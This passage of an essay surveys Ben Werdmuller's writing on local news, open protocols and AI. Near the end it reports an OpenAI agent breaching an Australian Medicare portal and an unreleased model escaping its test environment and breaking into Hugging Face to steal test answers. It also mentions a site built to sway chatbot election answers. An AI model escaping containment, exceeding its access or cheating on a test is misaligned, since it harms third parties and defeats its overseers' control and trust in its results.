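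Werdmuller says newsrooms shouldn't tolerate the risk of an open protocol depending too much on one company, so he was pleased to see independent organisations, including a new cooperative, taking over some of the work around AT Protocol. He also sits on the board of A New Social, the nonprofit behind Bridgy Fed, which connects Bluesky, Mastodon and other social networks built on open protocols. The nonprofit's chief technology officer is Ryan Barrett, whose earlier service, Bridgy, brought replies from Twitter back to Known.

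### Money and other doubts

In the interview that he and Kramer published in October, Werdmuller conceded of local newsrooms that "none of them have any money". He also worries that nonprofit funders now talk about picking winners and consolidating, which could leave the smallest newsrooms with even less.

He is on the board of Tiny News Collective, a nonprofit that supports small newsrooms, and says they have kept readers' trust because they know their communities well. His view deserves some weight because he has seen these newsrooms up close. But people may trust a small newsroom because they know its reporters, so a larger one may not be able to earn the same trust with community software.

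The newspaper company McClatchy plans to rebuild around AI. In November 2026, its executives told staff that its local journalism was no longer a viable business model, Keierleber (2026) reports in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*.

The journalist Shirish Kulkarni, who ran listening projects with very different groups of people in Wales, raises a more direct doubt about the thesis. Discussing Kulkarni's findings in *Journalism is rearranging the deckchairs. It needs to reinvent itself* (2026), Werdmuller calls it lazy to think that AI, better comment sections or a new business model will fix journalism before newsrooms have worked out why people need it. A temporary community space could easily become another of these fixes unless it changes what the journalists report as well as where readers talk to them.

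Downes likes the idea of communities making their own spaces, but thinks protocol writers have often tried to cover too much. He would let protocols govern the format of messages and leave their meaning to the community. Werdmuller wants to go further and write down an organisation's norms, such as "make space for every voice", in a form its software can follow.

His own fellowship posts have dealt more with newsroom culture than protocols. In *News needs entrepreneurs. Where will they come from?* (2026), he complains that newsrooms keep asking what The New York Times is doing, although most are far too small to copy it. He cites a Reuters Institute report in which 59% of digital leaders focused on improving their core products rather than reinventing them. He also cites a survey of newsroom AI projects in which only 20% involved experimenting with the business, mostly because a programme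 had paid for it. He wants the people who run newsroom products to have the training and authority to act as entrepreneurs.

Someone recently asked Werdmuller what the business model for news should be. He replied that newsrooms should start instead by asking how they can be most valuable to the people they serve. He knows from his experience with Known that a good answer to that question doesn't guarantee an income.

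## The werd.io blog and his writing about AI, 1998–2026

Werdmuller has been blogging since 1998, six years before Elgg. He has moved the blog between domains and now publishes it at werd.io. In June 2025 he imported it into Ghost, an open source publishing system that also sends newsletters. The import included even very short old posts, such as *@doublem44 I was!* (Werdmuller, 2015), which has no text beyond its title. That post looks like a Twitter reply, and Known could copy posts to Twitter, so the site probably ran on Known at the time.

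Werdmuller writes essays, but many of his posts are short comments on other people's articles, with links to them. Some contain almost no comment. In *AI gives the news you need*, Werdmuller (2024) said only that he couldn't quote the linked piece without ruining it and that people should read it. Most Fridays he also sends out a free roundup of a few links, sometimes reusing what he has already posted. For example, he repeated his remarks of 22 October 2026 on AI and news the next day, in a roundup he had misdated to September.

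Much of his writing about AI takes this form, so his arguments tend to be brief and often rely on the reporting in the article he is discussing.

### Vendors and newsrooms, 2023–2025

In 2023, when Werdmuller was still fairly new to nonprofit news, AI companies were courting news publishers. He compared them to the travelling salesman in *The Music Man*, who sells a town band instruments with no intention of giving the lessons he has promised. The companies said little about bias and told publishers they were late to adopt AI, although few other industries were using it widely either. He wondered whether his startup background gave him an unusual view of their pitch, or whether everyone else in news was quietly thinking the same.

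The conversation about AI at that year's Online News Association conference left Werdmuller angry for a month, he recalled in *Anti-scale*, a post from February 2024. He was responding to Tyler Fisher, who wanted journalism to stop competing on scale and seek "deeper connection and community". Werdmuller called this the only real path forward, and said that newsrooms that follow a hype cycle instead of their community's needs are likely to fail. He later took a very similar idea to Stanford.

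In May 2024 Werdmuller endorsed a warning against deals with AI vendors. He wrote that software companies "just want the training data" and don't care about news or value fact-checked articles more than others.

He seems to have relaxed a little since then. Fisher had criticised the American Journalism Project, which funds local news, for partnering with OpenAI. By October 2026 Werdmuller was crediting the same organisation's AI programmes with getting newsrooms to experiment with their business. ProPublica had also joined the OpenAI-backed Lenfest programme. He may see no contradiction, since his complaint in 2024 was mostly about companies that wanted only a newsroom's articles.

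Werdmuller found AI useful for proofreading and did not object to the technology itself. In February 2024 he praised the tool behind Semafor Signals, a news product in which an editor links several articles into one story. He liked that the tool gave journalists more to work with and left the writing to people.

He liked Henry Blodget's "AI-native" newsroom much less. Blodget, a co-founder of Business Insider, launched it in 2025 with virtual employees, told one, "Tess", that she looked great, and published the grateful reply. "What in the Stepford Wives?" Werdmuller wrote. Because Blodget had said he preferred human journalists, Werdmuller took the newsroom for a tone-deaf experiment, but he noticed the enthusiasm for staff available 24 hours a day.

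His position on writing has hardly changed. In October 2026 Werdmuller supported a rule at the magazine Current Affairs that lets journalists use AI in their work but not to write or illustrate their pieces. He was especially pleased that the rule was in the staff's contract, so management couldn't quietly drop it.

### Open models, data centres and regulation

His posts from 2026 range well beyond newsrooms. In *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, from July, Werdmuller argues that Chinese companies are right to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. US export controls leave these companies with enough chips to train a model but make it hard to serve one to the whole world, so they let other people run it. Customers can easily swap one model for another, and free models undercut the part of the business where American companies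 make their money.

Werdmuller thought Chinese models were about to take the lead, but by December the strongest public models were still American and the best Chinese ones were some months behind. He also has "serious concerns" about Chinese models reflecting their government's views, and would rather see open AI that people can run in the public interest.

The infrastructure built during the dotcom boom survived its collapse, and later companies built on it. Werdmuller expects the data centres of the AI boom to outlast it too, so he cares about the precedents companies set as they build them. When Amazon offered concessions to data centre protesters, he took them as evidence that protest works, though he considered the amount trivial for Amazon.

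Werdmuller is sceptical of most plans for paying the people whose work goes into AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that a reader's AI agent might pay a publisher 17 cents to read and summarise an article. Werdmuller doesn't believe such micropayments can save news. When publishers sued AI companies for theft, he asked whether the publishers themselves were treating writers fairly.

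In *Governance can prevent AI from being used to undermine democracy*, Werdmuller welcomed the United Nations talks on AI governance held in Geneva in July 2026. But he said he knew "with complete certainty" that no major vendor would follow the recommendations unless someone forced it to.

Werdmuller himself traces this distrust partly to Facebook. In October 2023 he called Erin Kissane's series on Meta's conduct in Myanmar required reading for anyone in tech. Less than two weeks later he praised a declaration on AI that started from the harms of unregulated social media. He connected Myanmar and AI in *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* (2026), where he writes that Facebook's teams had at least 15 warnings about Myanmar and prioritized other things.

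He sees AI companies making the same mistake with people far from Silicon Valley. In his example, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. He wants international regulation if markets and investors don't make the companies behave. He quotes the researcher Elizabeth Orembo, who says big technology firms concentrate on risks such as deception and bioweapons but neglect discrimination, surveillance and language failures. Werdmuller shares her priorities, which helps explain his impatience with talk of extinction.

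### When a chatbot delivers the news

Werdmuller himself has connected newsrooms' dependence on platforms to his worries about AI. In his interview with Kramer, he described local newsrooms losing visitors from search engines and social networks, and called AI "a new level of intermediation" that could squeeze them out further. He uses "intermediation" to mean a company or tool standing between a publisher and its readers, which he and Germuska warned about in their talks.

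Werdmuller developed this idea on 22 October in *News will be intermediated by AI. What's next?* (2026), which starts from a report by Gina Chua and Adiel Kaplan of the Tow-Knight Center for Journalism Futures that he had read in draft. They compare the AI information system to a three-layer cake. Most newsrooms are in the creation layer, supplying the information that goes into a chatbot's answers. The relationship with the user is in the consumption layer.

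Suppose Dana asks a chatbot every morning what is happening in her city. A local newsroom has reported that her bus route will close, and the chatbot summarizes the story in two sentences, so she has no reason to visit the newsroom's site. The chatbot also stores that she takes that bus to a night shift, and its answers suit her a little better the next day. The newsroom learns nothing about her, and if the chatbot's owner switches to a different source, she may never notice.

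Werdmuller points out that newsrooms have the least leverage in this arrangement. The company that runs the chatbot decides which publishers to feature. It also keeps a private profile of Dana that she usually can't take elsewhere, so she loses more by leaving the longer she stays. He therefore wants shared open infrastructure for newsrooms and standards that would let Dana control her profile and move it to a competitor.

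Werdmuller (2026) returned to the profiles on 28 October in *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, which cites a study of the memories ChatGPT stores about people. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories unilaterally, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. He asks what would happen if the police or the military wanted this information, and concludes that AI companies shouldn't have it at all. Young people may be especially exposed. Werdmuller had earlier highlighted a survey in which 48% of high-school chatbot users felt freer talking to a chatbot than to the people in their lives.

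The case for portability has some gaps. In July he had written that people could use ChatGPT one day and Claude the next with very little impact on their work, which makes lock-in seem like a small problem. Both claims can be true if the models are interchangeable but the stored profiles aren't. A portable profile would also help Dana more than it would help the newsroom, because her next chatbot could summarise the bus story just as well. And each time she moved it, another company that Werdmuller doesn't trust might get a copy. She could avoid this by keeping the profile herself and sharing only parts of it, but he doesn't explain how that would work.

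This remedy probably grew out of Werdmuller's work on Known or the export tool he wrote at Medium, though he doesn't say so in either October post. In November he wrote that he was looking for lessons from his years as an entrepreneur that could help journalism, but he was discussing leadership.

The effects he worries about are already visible. Two 23-year-olds in Argentina used AI to make a daily audio briefing that became the country's top news app. Werdmuller was impressed, and noted that any existing newsroom could have built one from its own stories. The app credits its sources aloud, but he guesses that very few listeners visit them.

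Werdmuller also discussed the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI to influence what chatbots said about the US midterms. In the Washington Post's tests, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Copilot also repeated one of the site's errors. Werdmuller wondered whether newsrooms should publish open, checked information to counter such sites, but said he wasn't sure they could win.

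Many publishers are instead hiding their work from AI companies' crawlers. Werdmuller, who has argued for the open web for most of his career, calls this "completely rational" for each of them but thinks it leaves everyone with less to read and build on. He doesn't claim to have a solution. He also sees little point in most chatbots on news sites, since people who want a chatbot already have one.

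### Are frontier models too dangerous?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a directive from the US Commerce Department. OpenAI then agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had approved.

Werdmuller responded late that month in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*. He thought the delays were "great marketing", because a product that the government considers too dangerous to release must be worth having. He also feared that the Trump administration could use a pause to shape how models describe the world, as more people rely on them for knowledge. He wrote that the only way to prove it wasn't doing so would be to open the models and their training to inspection, which he conceded was a long way off.

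OpenAI doesn't appear to have wanted this kind of publicity. Altman told employees that the limited release was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release about two weeks later, after further testing by a centre within the Commerce Department. But Werdmuller had said only that the delay would work as marketing, and it may have done so whether or not OpenAI liked it.

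Others shared his fear of political control. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (May 2026) describes critics who expected the White House to use licensing for censorship, for instance by refusing to approve models it considered "woke".

### "AI will be able to defeat you"

Werdmuller (2026) made a broader version of the marketing argument on 20 November in *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon*. He was responding to Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had told an interviewer that "pretty much all humans on Earth" would very likely become unemployable, and that AI would soon be able to defeat "you, personally". Werdmuller first objects that the thinking behind these claims reduces people's lives to measures of productivity.

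Werdmuller writes that AI is not better than human workers but can still take their jobs if someone decides it is good enough and cheap enough to replace them. He says McClatchy made that decision in its newsrooms. He expects AI to change some jobs, remove others and create new ones, much as spreadsheets did. He therefore sees the danger as "the people who deploy it" without understanding its limits, and the people who profit from devaluing human work.

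He accepts that some of these human risks are serious, including layoffs, AI used for tasks it isn't suited to, data centres that consume natural resources, and someone putting AI "in front of our nuclear weapons". But he calls superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, science fiction that "has so far not manifested", and says people are safe from it. Werdmuller thinks Lin's warning, which came days before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, made the product seem more powerful and valuable.

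The strongest point here is about jobs. An employer can replace someone with a worse substitute, so people can lose work to AI even if nobody has settled how clever it is. His claims about what AI can't do are weaker. He says it can't write a poem that speaks to the heart, yet in May Werdmuller himself, though wary of accusing anyone wrongly, thought AI had probably written the winner of a prestigious short story prize. He found the story's prose ridiculous, but the judges evidently disagreed.

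The sales motive doesn't fit everyone who gives such warnings. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81*. He is unlikely to have been trying to sell Anthropic's product by publicly criticizing the company as he left. The developer who blogs as antirez also believes AI may be very dangerous in the near future, and expects the first serious incident to happen inside a frontier lab. Like Werdmuller, he is relaxed about open-weight models, so he isn't just repeating the case for keeping AI in a few companies' hands.

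Werdmuller could reply that a sincere warning still makes the product sound powerful. He would probably be right, but a claim that helps a company's share price can also be true. He also picks an easy target when he dismisses a horde of self-improving nanobots that eats every living thing. People can fear extinction from AI without expecting anything so specific.

### Acts that nobody ordered

Two incidents from 2026 make it harder to separate dangerous people from dangerous AI. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

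The other began as a test of an unreleased OpenAI model's hacking skills, with the model's safety features switched off. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explains that the model broke out of its closed test environment and then found a way into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test.

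Werdmuller wrote about the Hugging Face breach in July, in *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems*. He blamed OpenAI for failing to cut its test environment off from the internet, and Hugging Face for leaving its main database open to attack. He told newsrooms to insist that AI vendors keep none of their data, and preferably to run models on their own machines. Otherwise, he wrote, their work would be open to "cowboys, hackers, and, apparently, misconfigured robots".

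One can only infer from that post what he would say about the Medicare incident, but he would probably blame OpenAI for giving an agent too much freedom and too little supervision, and ask how well the portal's owners had protected it. On that reading, the risk still comes from people, because they made the decisions that let the agent in.

But Werdmuller also wrote in July that the models had attacked Hugging Face "autonomously". People made the attack possible without choosing the target or wanting the result. His November comparison to spreadsheets doesn't fit this case, because the models broke into another company to cheat on a test.

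If a risk counts as human whenever somebody could have prevented it, an AI that escaped its makers and killed everyone would count too, since a company would have built it and failed to contain it. Werdmuller's list of human risks includes AI that is "negligently designed and negligently deployed". His argument is a good one for holding companies responsible, but it doesn't show that the harm they could cause has a limit. His main evidence that we are safe from superintelligence is that it hasn't appeared yet.
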